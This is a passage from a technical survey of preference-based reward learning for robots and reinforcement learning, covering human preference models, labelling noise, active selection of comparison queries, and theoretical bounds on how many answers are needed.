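The ridge formula helps to explain why. Suppose the expert prefers B, and under some candidate utility B is better by 0.1. This answer favours that candidate over its opposite by more than 7 to 1 if the program assumes an M of 0.25, but by only 2 to 1 if it assumes an M of 1. With the higher M, the program learns less from the same answer, so its next behaviours are poorer and closer together in value. Closer values lead to more mistakes. A user with an M of 0.25 makes mistakes on 12 percent of pairs that differ by 0.1, but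 on 36 percent of pairs that differ by 0.02.

The experiment doesn't show that a program should always trust its user. It never tried an assumed value below the true one, so it didn't measure the harm from too much trust. Under the ridge model that harm could be severe, because one answer that contradicts a gap larger than the assumed M permanently eliminates the true utility. The simulated user's mistakes also followed the same noise model that the program used, and real people's mistakes may not.

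### What people compare when they compare clips

The usual way of applying Bradley-Terry to behaviour assumes that people add up the rewards inside each clip. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample. One clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall it has not yet hit, and the other shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The scrape incurs a penalty and the approach to the wall does not, so the sum favours the car that is about to crash. Most people would presumably prefer the clip in which the car escapes.

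They proposed that people judge decisions instead, by a quantity called regret:

regret = Σ [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)]

V*(s) is the best return the agent could still get from state s, and Q*(s, a) is the best it could get after taking action a there. The difference, V*(s) − Q*(s, a), is the action's regret, the return lost by taking it. The probability that the expert prefers one clip to another still follows the Bradley-Terry model, but the expert is more likely to prefer the clip with lower regret, rather than the one with higher reward.

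Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested both ideas on people in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025). Participants first learned the rules of a delivery game, in which each move cost a point, a coin earned one and the destination earned 50. They then compared short paths. In three of the study's five control groups, which received no coaching in how to compare, people chose the path with the higher sum of rewards in 48.6, 53.7 and 60.0 percent of cases, and the path with lower regret in 55.9, 68.8 and 72.9 percent. The groups had 42, 10 and 10 members, and one compared paths in a different game. Regret predicted the choices better in all three groups, but still failed to predict more than a quarter of them.

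Regret requires the expert to recognise the best action in every situation, which someone who has never flown a helicopter may not be able to do. The preference model in *SP3O* (2026) lies between the two. It accounts for what is likely to happen after the clip ends, but the person only needs to understand how the policy in the clip will continue to act, which they can partly learn by watching it.

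The other option is to get people to answer in a way that fits the formula. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught one group to add up rewards, which raised the share of choices matching the sum's predictions from 53.7 to 75.5 percent. Just rewording the question from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" also moved answers slightly toward those predictions. Asking about "better decision-making" had no significant effect, perhaps because people were already judging decisions.

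However, a better fit did not guarantee a better objective. The program learned comparatively poor reward functions from the answers of the group that had learned to add up rewards. Knox's team had already proved that even unlimited answers of this kind are not enough to recover the right reward function in some settings, such as when the answers contain no noise. In theory, answers based on regret do not have this weakness.

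### One score for everybody

Bradley-Terry also assumes that each behaviour has a single score. Under this assumption, if B beats A 62 percent of the time and C beats B 62 percent of the time, C must beat A 73 percent of the time. Real preferences can break this rule or even go in circles. A person might choose B over A because it is faster, C over B because it is smoother, and then A over C because it is safer. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists such cycles among the known violations of the model, along with differences between people. According to a result the paper cites, researchers cannot identify the mixture of tastes in a group from comparisons of two options and need rankings of three or more.

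*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) proves that the model holds exactly when the winner and the loser of each pair come from independent sources, such as one program that generates good examples and another that generates bad ones. Developers can arrange this for synthetic data. Showing a person two attempts by the same agent does not ensure this independence, so the model is only an approximation in that setting.

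The assumed shape of the curve can also be wrong. In the simulations in *Sign-SZPO* (2025), the chance of choosing an option rose linearly with its advantage, while most of the learning methods assumed the Bradley-Terry curve. Most of those methods performed significantly worse as a result. The best method used only the direction of the preference and made no assumption about the curve.

### Errors that follow a pattern

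*Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) reports that labellers disagree with each other about 25 percent of the time, and cites evidence that learning can degrade significantly when 10 percent of labels are wrong. If all the disagreement came from independent mistakes, each person would be wrong about 15 percent of the time. Some of the disagreement must reflect real differences in taste, so 15 percent is better read as an upper estimate.

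The pattern of the expert's errors may matter more than their number. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that people confuse runs that look alike, even when their rewards differ. For example, two clips of a robot playing football may differ only in whether a barely visible ball moves. The Bradley-Terry model predicts few mistakes here because the gap in reward is large, but people will make many.

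Li's team simulated such errors on walking and running robots, with 10 to 40 percent of the answers wrong. They tested RIME, a leading method for filtering out bad answers, designed for random errors. Some of the patterned errors significantly reduced its performance, and in most settings methods with no filter outperformed it. Because the errors were generated by formulas, the study doesn't show how often people make them.

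Some answers that look like errors reflect a real preference. In a study in *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared robot clips with each clip's true return displayed above it. In some pairs, most of them still chose the clip with the lower return because the other looked clumsy or indirect. A Bradley-Terry network could learn this preference, but these choices count as errors when a labeller's accuracy is measured against the benchmark's reward, as it usually is.

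### Answers with no stable preference behind them

All these methods assume that the person has a preference to report. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose the better of two chatbot responses and then justify the choice. In 200 cases, the justification page showed the response they had rejected, labelled as their choice. Participants noticed only 9 percent of the swaps, and some praised details found only in the rejected response. This suggests that many of the original choices were too weakly held to remember or defend, though it doesn't make them wrong, since people made them before the swap.

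Wu also measured how wrong labels affect a Bradley-Terry reward model. Reversing 30 percent of the labels did little harm when they belonged to the clearest pairs, but nearly destroyed the signal when they belonged to the closest ones. The second test is harsher than ordinary confusion because it reversed every selected label, while a person who cannot tell two responses apart will choose at random and get about half right.

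In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two sets of ratings of chatbot behaviour. When they removed the least consistent raters, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6 percent of prompts. Removing those raters moved the average rating by 13 points on a 100-point scale, though it should have stayed roughly the same if their inconsistency had been random.

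Harm is a contested idea, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences where one option is clearly better. People should be able to judge reliably which of two robots moved further to the right. Judging which one moved more naturally, or kept a more comfortable distance, is closer to the cases they worry about. Their main remedy is to ask some questions twice, in different sessions or different words, and see whether the answers agree. These repeats take up a small share of a data set with thousands of answers, but a robot meant to learn from 15 would have to use several of them to check the person's consistency instead of learning the task.

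## Choosing the next question

A program that has recorded 506 behaviours could ask an expert to compare any of 127,765 pairs, but the expert may only have the patience for fifteen. Many of those comparisons would waste the expert's time, either because the program can already predict the answer or because the answer would not change what the robot does next. The program therefore uses a selection criterion to score each possible question and asks the one with the highest score.

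Every such criterion needs an estimate of the remaining uncertainty about the objective. That estimate can be a probability distribution over possible objectives or, more simply, a few networks fitted to the same answers.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

Christiano and colleagues used three reward networks, each trained on a different random resample of the answers. The program drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it meant to show. Each network predicted the chance that a person would prefer clip B, and the program kept the pairs on which the predictions varied most:

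V = [(p₁ − p̄)² + (p₂ − p̄)² + (p₃ − p̄)²] / 3

Here p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the three predictions and p̄ is their average. If the networks predict 90, 50 and 10 percent, V is about 0.107. If all three predict 50 percent, V is 0. The average is 50 percent in both cases, but in the second all three networks rate the clips as equally good, so the expert's choice between them would be close to random.

The method takes little computation because it needs only a few extra networks and no new training for each question. Christiano's team called it a crude approximation, and three networks are a small sample of the functions that would fit the answers.

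### Information gain

Information gain measures the same kind of disagreement in bits:

information gain = H(p̄) − average of H(p_w)

H(p) is the uncertainty, in bits, of an answer that is "yes" with probability p, and p_w is the probability of "yes" if w is the true objective. The first term is the program's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the program knew the objective, which comes from the person's own hesitation. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains that subtracting the second term favours questions the person can answer confidently. If the three networks are equally likely to be the true objective, the first pair of clips gives 1 − 0.65 = 0.35 bits and the second gives 1 − 1 = 0.

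An earlier criterion called volume removal lacks the second term. It selects questions that rule out as many candidate objectives as possible whichever way the person answers, so it favours questions with two equally likely answers. Showing the same trajectory twice meets this criterion, even though the answer reveals nothing about the objective. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) points out this flaw and shows that information gain avoids it with about the same amount of computation. Volume removal can also choose badly when the two trajectories differ, and *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) gives an example in which the person can barely tell them apart.

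*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) compared the two criteria with simulated users in four environments and with real people in three, one of which used a physical robot. Each person answered 15 questions chosen by each criterion. Information gain led to fewer wrong answers, especially among the early questions, and to faster learning.

### What an answer is worth

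Bits measure how much the program learns about the objective, but the expert wants good behaviour. Suppose the program has narrowed the objective down to two equally likely candidates and knows four behaviours:

| Behaviour | Worth under objective 1 | Worth under objective 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| b | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| c | 11 | 9.5 | 10.25 |
| d | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the program stopped now, it would choose c, for an average of 10.25. If it can ask one more question, and the expert never errs, it can score each pair in two ways.

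The expected utility of selection, or EUS, treats the pair as an offer. The expert takes whichever behaviour they prefer, and the score is what that behaviour is worth on average:

EUS(x, y) = E[max(U(x), U(y))]

The expected posterior utility, or EPU, treats the pair as a question. The program hears the answer, updates its beliefs and then chooses the best of all the behaviours it knows, including those it did not show:

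EPU(x, y) = P(x chosen) × (best average worth once x is chosen) + P(y chosen) × (best average worth once y is chosen)

Subtracting 10.25, the value of stopping now, from the EPU gives the expected value of information.

| Pair | Information in bits | EUS | EPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 1 | 10 | 10.5 |
| b and c | 1 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| a and c | 0 | 10.25 | 10.25 |
| c and d | 0 | 10.25 | 10.25 |

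The expert's choice between a and b or between b and c reveals which objective is correct. After either question, the program can pick c under objective 1 and b under objective 2, for an average of 10.5. Information gain and EPU therefore rate the two questions equally. EUS rates the second question higher because a is never the best behaviour. An expert offered a and b gets 10 under either objective, while one offered b and c gets 11 under objective 1 and 10 under objective 2.

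A pair can have a high EUS without making an informative question. The expert prefers c to d under both objectives, so the answer contains no information. The pair still scores 10.25, more than a and b, but only because c is good under either objective. However, the pair with the highest EUS of all is guaranteed to be a question of the greatest possible value.

### Why the best offer is also the best question

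Viappiani and Boutilier (2010) proved this guarantee in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*. They studied systems that recommend products, where a shop wants to show things the customer will like and also to learn the customer's taste. Although these aims seem to conflict, the set with the highest EUS also has the highest EPU, and its two scores are equal. This holds for sets of any fixed size, including pairs.

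*Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2011) summarised the two-step proof a year later. The first step shows that the EPU of a pair is never lower than its EUS, because once the expert has answered, the program can always use the behaviour the expert chose.

The second step is to replace each behaviour in any pair with the best one the program could pick if the expert chose the original. In the example, a and b become c and b. The new pair's EUS is at least as high as the old pair's EPU, because an expert who chooses freely between c and b does at least as well as one who accepts the program's pick. So no pair has an EPU above the highest EUS. By the first step, the pair with the highest EUS has an EPU at least that high, so it is also the best question.

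This saves computation because EUS is much easier to calculate. To find a pair's EPU, the program must search all the options for the best one after each possible answer, whereas for EUS it needs only the values of the two options in the pair. The saving matters even more in reinforcement learning, where finding the best behaviour after a hypothetical answer can require training a new policy.

EUS also allows shortcuts. A greedy method picks the best single option and then adds whichever one raises the score most, and mathematical guarantees limit how far its result can fall below the best. In the example it picks c, then b. Another method, query iteration, starts from any set and repeats the replacement step until nothing changes. It has no such guarantee but is faster still. Viappiani and Boutilier give these times for choosing a question:

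| Number of options | Exact EPU | Exact EUS | Greedy EUS | Query iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 187 | 1,815 seconds | 405 seconds | 1.02 seconds | 0.15 seconds |
| 506 | 2 weeks | 2 days | 0.93 seconds | 0.05 seconds |

A user who loses patience can stop at any point and will already have seen the best options the system could offer. In *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets*, Viappiani and Boutilier (2020) also prove a version of the equivalence for systems that don't use probabilities and instead judge each set of options by its worst case.

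The theorem has two main limits. First, it is exact for experts who never err and, with a small qualification about the size of the set, for experts who err at a constant rate, but it is only approximate under the Bradley-Terry model, although the gap between the best offer and the best question was small in practice. Second, it is "myopic", meaning that it identifies the best next question as if no others would follow.

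### APRIL's approximation

In APRIL, Akrour and colleagues adapted EUS to robot controllers. The expert compares each new behaviour with the best one so far, so the program only has to choose the new one. The exact score averages over every set of feature weights that agrees with the expert's answers, which is impractical to compute when there are many features. APRIL replaces that average with two calculations.

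For a candidate run with features u, and a best run so far with features u*, the program fits the maximum-margin objective twice. One fit, w⁺, adds the imaginary answer that the new run wins. The other, w⁻, adds the answer that it loses. The candidate's approximate score is

AEUS = (w⁺·u) / F(w⁺) + (w⁻·u*) / F(w⁻)

averaged over several runs of the same policy. F is the quantity that the support vector machine minimises. A large F means that the imaginary answer is hard to reconcile with the real ones, so dividing by F gives an unlikely answer less influence. Each candidate run requires two fits, and in the cancer experiment the program averaged over 11 runs per policy.

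This score replaces the novelty bonus that the group added by hand in 2011. The ordinary fit gives zero weight to a situation that no earlier run contained, but the fit that assumes the new run wins gives it a positive weight. The score therefore includes some credit for the possibility that the expert will like that situation.

When the best run is fixed, choosing the highest EUS means choosing the largest expected improvement over that run. Brochu's image-design tool used this principle and halved the number of clicks its users needed. The theorem does not cover APRIL, because APRIL fixes one side of the pair. If the best behaviour so far is a, then b has an EUS of 10 and c has an EUS of 10.25, so the program shows c, even though c is already certain to win. Showing b would have settled which objective was correct. The program asks about b and c in the next round, so it needs two questions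 instead of one, but the expert sees a good behaviour sooner.

Akrour's team first tested the approximation on an artificial problem with no robot. The program had to find the best of 1,000 random points under a hidden linear objective, using only comparisons. The approximation worked about as well as an estimate of EUS from 10,000 sampled objectives. Choosing points at random did worse, but the gap closed as the number of dimensions rose from 10 to 100.

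The main tests used a simulated expert on the mountain car and cancer treatment problems, with 101 runs of each experiment. For the mountain car, the expert preferred the attempt that reached the top sooner or, if neither did, the one that came closer. The cancer simulation started with a tumour of size 1.3 and no toxicity, ran for 12 months and included up to four levels of random noise. APRIL matched inverse reinforcement learning after 15 rankings on both problems, while an evolutionary search that used the rankings directly did not match it within the rounds tested.

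Inverse reinforcement learning started with a large advantage because it received an expert trajectory, while APRIL received only rankings. The demonstration was especially useful for the cancer problem, probably because a good treatment keeps the patient free of tumour and toxicity much of the time, so the program could learn from the example to give that state a high weight. Inverse reinforcement learning took longer on the mountain car, where the features don't include the goal.

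Replacing a demonstration with fifteen bits is a good result for people who cannot demonstrate the task. It is weaker evidence for the selection criterion, because the team did not test the same learner with randomly chosen questions on these two problems. They made that comparison only on the artificial problem, where the criterion's advantage shrank as the number of dimensions increased. The team also treated the answers as essentially correct when fitting, which suits a simulated expert better than a real one.

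### Uncertainty that makes no difference

An answer can reveal the objective without helping the program decide what to do. Suppose that, of the four behaviours, c is worth 10.5 under objective 2 instead of 9.5, which makes it the best behaviour under both objectives. Asking about a and b still yields one full bit, since the answer reveals which objective is correct, but the answer has no value because the program would choose c either way.

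*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the same problem with a robot that collects food for a person whose liking for cherries, pears, apples and corn is unknown. The robot can move only four steps, and two routes could be the best. Both pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so they differ only in whether the robot brings the apple or the corn. Estimating the reward accurately for every food requires asking about all four, but finding the better route requires asking only about the apple and the corn.

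A policy's expected return is the sum, over all states, of how often the policy visits the state times the reward there. When the program subtracts one route's return from the other's, the cherry cancels out. Lindner's method, IDRL, applies this in three steps:

1. It draws several objectives from its current distribution and trains a policy for each. Every one of these policies might turn out to be the best.
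2. It picks the two policies whose difference in return is most uncertain.
3. It asks the question expected to reduce that uncertainty most.

The team tested IDRL on two simulated robots that had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. After 20 questions about the reward, answered by a program, the figures below show how far the resulting policy fell short of one trained on the true reward:

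| How the program chose its questions | Swimming robot | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information gain about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| IDRL | 2.4 | 2.2 |

Choosing questions by information gain about the reward did slightly worse than choosing them at random. It spread the questions along the whole corridor, while IDRL's questions started near the robot's starting position and shifted farther along as the robot learned to move. IDRL found much better policies without necessarily learning a more accurate reward function.

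These gains require a lot of computation. IDRL took about 40 hours in the corridor experiments, compared with two or three for the simpler methods, because it kept retraining its candidate policies. Training them once, at the start, cut the time to between 10 and 20 hours but raised the shortfalls to 7.6 and 12. The advantage also varies with the task. IDRL was only slightly better than information gain in a simple driving simulator. With 1,400 comparisons on standard robot tasks, it learned faster on average but did worse than random choice in a few environments, including HalfCheetah, a running robot.

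### When random questions do better

The best-known evidence against choosing questions cleverly comes from the 2017 study itself, in which Christiano and colleagues reran their experiments with clips chosen at random instead of by disagreement. They used 700 simulated answers for each robot task, averaging over five runs, and 5,500 for each Atari game, averaging over three. Choosing by disagreement made performance worse on some tasks. They concluded that a program should ideally choose questions by their expected value of information, and left that to future work.

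Later studies found that elaborate criteria often beat random choice only slightly. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) offers one explanation. Many newer methods search everything the agent has ever done for informative clips. In the paper's simple navigation task, the clips chosen this way usually showed places the current policy no longer visited. Answers about those clips could improve the reward function overall without helping the agent with its current problem.

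Their simpler remedy was to choose clips at random from the ten most recent runs, using one reward network instead of three. They tested it with a program supplying all the answers. On six simulated walking, running and standing tasks, the full method clearly outperformed two leading methods that chose by disagreement. Drawing 20 or 50 percent of the questions from the whole archive reduced its performance. The method also changed how the agent trained and cut each answered clip into many shorter examples, so its lead did not come from question selection alone. Asking about recent behaviour helped when the team tested it separately, but the change to training was also essential.

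Hu's explanation does not account for the 2017 failures. As the team notes, agents that train only on their latest behaviour, as Christiano's did, have no archive of old clips to choose from. A more likely cause is the rough estimate of uncertainty from three networks.

Concentrating on current behaviour can also mean missing information that will matter later. Hu's team gives the example of a robot that is trying to pick up blocks while its overseer answers a question about not harming people. The answer does not help with the blocks, but the owner may want the robot to have it before it is needed. Lindner's team similarly warns that IDRL may not be the best way to learn a reward function for use in other environments.

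### Balancing quality and uncertainty

Several recent methods give each candidate a score for quality and another for uncertainty. Cercola and colleagues first draw one plausible objective from their distribution and pick the best candidate under it. They then choose its rival by

J = α × (standardised strength) + (1 − α) × (standardised variance)

Strength is the rival's predicted chance of winning, and variance measures how uncertain that prediction is. The program chooses comparisons by strength alone when α = 1 and by variance alone when α = 0. In 38 runs on a two-dimensional test function, α = 0.5 required the fewest comparisons. That function was smooth, so the best balance may well be different when a person judges a robot.

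Defresne, Mandi and Guns (2025), in *Preference Elicitation for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization*, change the balance over time. Their task is to find the right trade-off between goals such as the length of a delivery route and its fuel consumption. An ensemble of weights scores each solution by

(1 − γ) × mean + γ × standard deviation, with γ = 1/t

where t is the number of the question. The first question depends entirely on uncertainty, and by the tenth, quality has 90 percent of the weight. The two highest-scoring solutions may be nearly identical, so the program first sorts the solutions into clusters and then takes the best from each of two random clusters. On a routing problem and a task of configuring a computer, the full method needed fewer questions than earlier ones of its type.

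A program can also decide not to ask. Daniel, Viering and colleagues, in *Active Reward Learning*, had an expert give numerical ratings to a robot's attempts at grasping objects. After each round of practice, the program picked the most promising attempt by one of several standard criteria. It requested a rating only if the expert had not yet rated that attempt and

σ / √β > λ

Here σ is the program's uncertainty about the rating, β is the variance due to the expert's inconsistency, and λ is a threshold set by the designer. When the program's uncertainty is small compared with the noise in the ratings, another rating would add little, so the robot continues practising alone. The team found that this rule reduced the number of requests while performance stayed high.

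### Asking about what earlier teaching missed

The methods so far usually start with little information about what the person wants. A household robot may start with demonstrations, but these can mislead it. Someone guiding a robot arm that carries coffee may keep the cup away from a laptop but forget to keep it away from a person nearby. A program that gives every part of the demonstration equal weight will infer that distance from people hardly matters and waste its first questions correcting that mistake.

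Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, deal with this by changing the program's initial beliefs, which they call an informed prior. The method sorts the features of the task into three groups and treats each differently:

| Feature, in the coffee example | What the demonstrations show | Initial belief about its weight |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the laptop | The person controlled it consistently | Keep the estimate from the demonstrations |
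| Distance from the human | The person neglected it | Discard the estimate and treat all values as equally likely |
| Distance from an apple | It has nothing to do with the task | Assume a weight close to zero |

The team's earlier work showed how to detect neglected features from their variance in the demonstrations. To find irrelevant ones, the program describes the task to a language model and asks ten times whether each feature matters. The more often the answer is no, the more tightly the program holds that feature's weight near zero.

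The program then chooses questions by ordinary information gain. Most of the remaining uncertainty concerns the neglected features, so this criterion automatically selects pairs of trajectories that differ in those features.

Each question can also come with an explanation. In the coffee task, the screen might display a message that the robot is uncertain about the distance to the laptop, with a request to focus on that distance. The program then interprets the answer as a judgement about that feature alone, so comparing two trajectories with the same value for that feature would yield no information, even if they differed in other ways.

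The simulations used a robot arm in two scenes, one with a coffee cup and a laptop and the other with a kitchen utensil and a stove. A simulated person gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of the four relevant features. The team ran each of the 20 combinations of scene and neglected features five times. The score was the average true reward of the 20 trajectories the program ranked highest, scaled to the range of rewards available. On average, the informed prior beat standard active learning by 13.0 percent after 5 questions and by 11.3 percent after 10. The largest gap, 30.8 percent, came after four questions in the stove scene, when the demonstrations had neglected both the distance to the human and whether the utensil pointed at the human.

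The improvement came from both discarding bad evidence and asking better questions. One alternative, which kept the misleading estimates but chose questions only for what they would reveal about the neglected features, learned more slowly. Another corrected only the irrelevant features and achieved part of the gain. The method depends on classifying features correctly. When the program wrongly classed a well-taught feature as neglected, it discarded a good estimate and started at a disadvantage.

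In simulation, explanations made little difference when the demonstrations had neglected two features. When the demonstrations had neglected only one, explanations improved performance at first, but it then declined. Every answer concerned the same feature, so the program learned nothing about how to balance it against the others. The weight vector also had a limited length, so raising the weight on that feature forced the other weights to shrink.

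The team then tested the coffee scene on 12 people, with and without the informed prior and with and without explanations. Each person used all four versions and answered 10 questions on each of two tasks per version, 80 in all. The informed prior and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward, by about the same amount, and combining them helped more. With explanations, people also found the questions easier to answer and understood their purpose better. They did not feel significantly more able to express what the robot needed to learn, and their rankings of the four versions showed no significant preference. Some disliked having to focus on one feature when they wanted to balance several.

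In this study, a simulated demonstrator provided the flawed demonstrations, the team gave the program the correct list of neglected features, and participants received the four goals in advance. The study is good evidence that people can answer targeted questions well, but it does not test whether the program can infer from a real person's demonstrations what that person neglected.

Merker's team also ran the learned objectives on a physical arm carrying a knife through a kitchen with a stove and a cat, which the team's computer model represented as a box. When the demonstrations had neglected the cat, the paths from standard active learning still came much closer to it after 10 questions than those from the informed prior. When the demonstrations had neglected blade direction, all the methods produced similar paths, even the one that asked random questions. The stored trajectories varied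 so widely in blade direction that almost any pair was informative about it.

The team also compared the effort of answering questions with the effort of physically guiding the arm. The data on guiding came from a separate group of 12 people in the team's earlier study, who gave corrective demonstrations in response to explanations. On the NASA-TLX scale from 0 to 100, physical demand averaged 3.8 for answering questions with explanations and 31.7 for demonstrations. Overall workload was 17.4 for the questions and 24.2 for the demonstrations, but the difference was not statistically significant. Excluding physical demand, the scores were 20.1 and 22.7. Questions without explanations had an overall workload of about 25, no lower than the demonstrations. The comparison is rough because the groups were small and separate, but it suggests that replacing demonstrations with questions saves physical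 effort without necessarily making the task less mentally tiring.

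## How many answers are needed in theory

Suppose the expert's true objective is one of 1,024 candidates, all equally likely. The best possible question splits the remaining candidates in half, so one error-free yes-or-no answer leaves 512, two leave 256, and ten leave only one. Nine answers cannot always identify the objective, because they can form only 512 different patterns and each of the 1,024 candidates needs its own.

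Mistakes raise the number of answers needed. If one answer in ten is wrong at random, each answer gives at most 0.53 bits of information about the objective, because the mistakes account for the other 0.47 bits of uncertainty in the answer. Picking out one candidate in 1,024 requires 10 bits, or about 19 such answers on average.

These numbers grow slowly, so even a million candidates take only 20 error-free answers, or about 38 if some are wrong. But theorems about reinforcement learning give figures in the thousands, largely because good policies are hard to tell apart. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an expert comparing two runs whose returns differ by 0.1 picks the better one only 52.5 percent of the time. Such an answer carries at most 0.0018 bits, so the program needs about 550 of them to learn one bit. If the difference is half as large, each answer carries a quarter as much information.

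### A bound for finite problems

Theorists call a policy near-optimal if its expected return is within ε of the best possible. A method's query complexity is the number of answers it needs to find such a policy with a required probability, such as 95 percent. Xu, Wang and colleagues gave the first general analysis of how many comparisons this takes in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2020). They count comparisons separately from steps in the environment.

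Their problems have S states, A actions and runs of L steps, with the best achievable return scaled to lie between 0 and 1. In the worst case, every method needs a number of comparisons of order

S·A / ε²

"Of order" means the formula leaves out constant factors and logarithms. The bound follows from an earlier one for ordinary reinforcement learning. Roughly, in the hardest problems the program has to test every action in every state, and each test has to detect a difference of about ε. Halving ε therefore quadruples the number of comparisons.

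Xu's team also designed a method that needs about L² times this number. It works backwards from the end of a run. In each state that can occur at the last step, the expert compares runs with different actions until one action wins. The program then moves back one step and compares runs that start with each action and continue with the winners already found. Errors from the L steps can add up, so the choice of each winner has to be accurate to about ε/L, which accounts for the factor of L².

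To get the agent to a particular state, the program temporarily rewards it for arriving there. This takes practice but no answers. A variant of the method reduces the practice by a factor of about L/ε, but increases the number of comparisons by a factor of about S/L. With 1,000 states, runs of 10 steps and an ε of 0.1, both factors are about 100.

These guarantees assume that a better policy wins more than half of its comparisons, by a margin at least proportional to its advantage. Even an expert who never makes mistakes can violate this assumption. In an example from the paper, a risky policy earns 1 in a tenth of its runs and nothing in the rest, while a safe policy always earns 0.01. The risky policy earns ten times more on average, but an error-free expert comparing individual runs prefers the safe one 90 percent of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the expert's choice between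 0 and 0.01 is nearly random, so the risky policy wins 52 percent of comparisons. Xu and colleagues also prove that, with error-free comparisons of runs, policy A can win most comparisons against B, B against C, and C against A.

### Exploring before asking

The bound of SA/ε² grows with the number of states, even when the expert's wishes are simple. A warehouse robot may face millions of situations, while its owner cares only about speed, breakages and keeping clear of people. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove that in such cases the number of human answers can depend on the complexity of the reward alone. Their method explores before it asks anything:

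1. The agent explores without a reward until the program can predict where its actions lead.
2. The program looks for two policies whose features differ in ways that earlier pairs have not covered. It repeats this to build up a set of pairs, and the agent performs a run of each policy.
3. The expert compares all the pairs.
4. The program fits a reward to the answers and trains a policy on it.

If the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, the number of answers is of order

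κ²d² / ε²

leaving out the length of the runs and the size of the weights. The constant κ depends on how widely returns can differ. The number of states does not appear because the agent learns how the environment works by itself. An earlier method by Pacchiano and colleagues asked for an answer after every pair of runs, including those that mainly taught it about the environment. Its bound is of order (S²Ad + κ²d²)/ε². With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 10 features, S²Ad is 100 million, while κ²d² is about 2,600 if all returns lie between 0 and 1. Zhan's agent still has to perform about as many runs as Pacchiano's, but nobody has to judge most of them. The same runs can also serve for learning other rewards, so a manufacturer could explore once and then question each customer separately.

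The guarantee requires that the expert's answers follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the exploration method learns the environment accurately, and that a short list of features captures what the expert wants. Without such a list, the program needs a separate weight for every combination of state and action. With 25 states and 5 actions, d is then 125 and d² is 15,625.

*Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning* (Kong, 2023) shows that the same approach works with questions about the reward for a single action in a single state. The number of questions depends on the length of a run and the complexity of the reward function. It does not increase as ε shrinks, so a more accurate policy takes more exploration but no more questions.

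### When the answers are too predictable

The constant κ is 1 divided by the slope of the Bradley-Terry curve at the widest possible gap g between two returns:

κ = 2 + exp(g) + exp(−g)

κ is about 5 for a gap of 1, 150 for a gap of 5 and 22,000 for a gap of 10. At a gap of 10, the expert prefers the worse run only about once in 22,000 comparisons, so the answers give almost no information about whether the gap is 10 or 11. Since the number of answers grows with κ², Zhan's guarantee becomes useless for long runs that can collect a large total reward. To address this, the team proposes asking about single actions, whose values usually differ less. However, like the regret model of human preferences, this approach assumes that the expert knows how well the agent could do after each action.

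A program may not need to measure a wide gap between two options accurately, because it already knows which is better. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) proves a version of this for problems with only one state, in which the program repeatedly offers two options and is told which is better. As it learns, it increasingly compares options that are both close to the best, where the Bradley-Terry curve is steep and answers are most informative about small differences. The main term of the paper's bound therefore doesn't contain κ, and the paper concludes that learning from preferences is as statistically efficient as learning from direct rewards.

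They assume Bradley-Terry answers and a reward function from a known class, which can be very broad. Their bound still has a lower-order term proportional to κ. This term matters less as the number of questions grows, but when κ is 22,000 it could easily dominate the bound for the first few dozen questions.

### Fewer questions or better behaviour while learning

A robot that learns in someone's home also has to behave acceptably while it is still learning. Here, regret means the total return the agent loses over T rounds by not following the best policy from the start. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2022) proved in *Human-in-the-loop* that regret can grow as slowly as √T for broad classes of environments and preferences, provided that some policy wins at least half its comparisons against every other. Their method needs an answer from the expert in every round. It also needs a search over policies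 that is computationally intractable even for finite problems, according to Wu and Sun (2023) in *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*.

Wu and Sun's method runs in a reasonable time and can skip questions. It compares a run of the current policy with a run of the previous one. Before asking, it draws random pairs of plausible reward functions and checks how much they disagree about the difference between the two runs. It asks the expert only if the average disagreement exceeds a threshold. A designer who sets the threshold at T^(−β), with β between 0 and ½, gets

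regret of order T^(1−β) and questions of order T^(2β)

For 10,000 rounds, leaving out all other factors, this gives:

| β | Questions | Average loss per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 100 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 10,000 | 0.01 |

The number of questions again grows as 1/ε², so reducing the average loss by a factor of ten takes a hundred times as many. Sekhari and colleagues had already proved that no method can improve on this trade-off in the worst case. Other parts of Wu and Sun's bound on questions may be improvable, since it grows with the fourth power of the number of features. Their analysis assumes that weighted sums of known features determine both the reward and the probabilities of the next state.

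### Choosing a whole batch of questions

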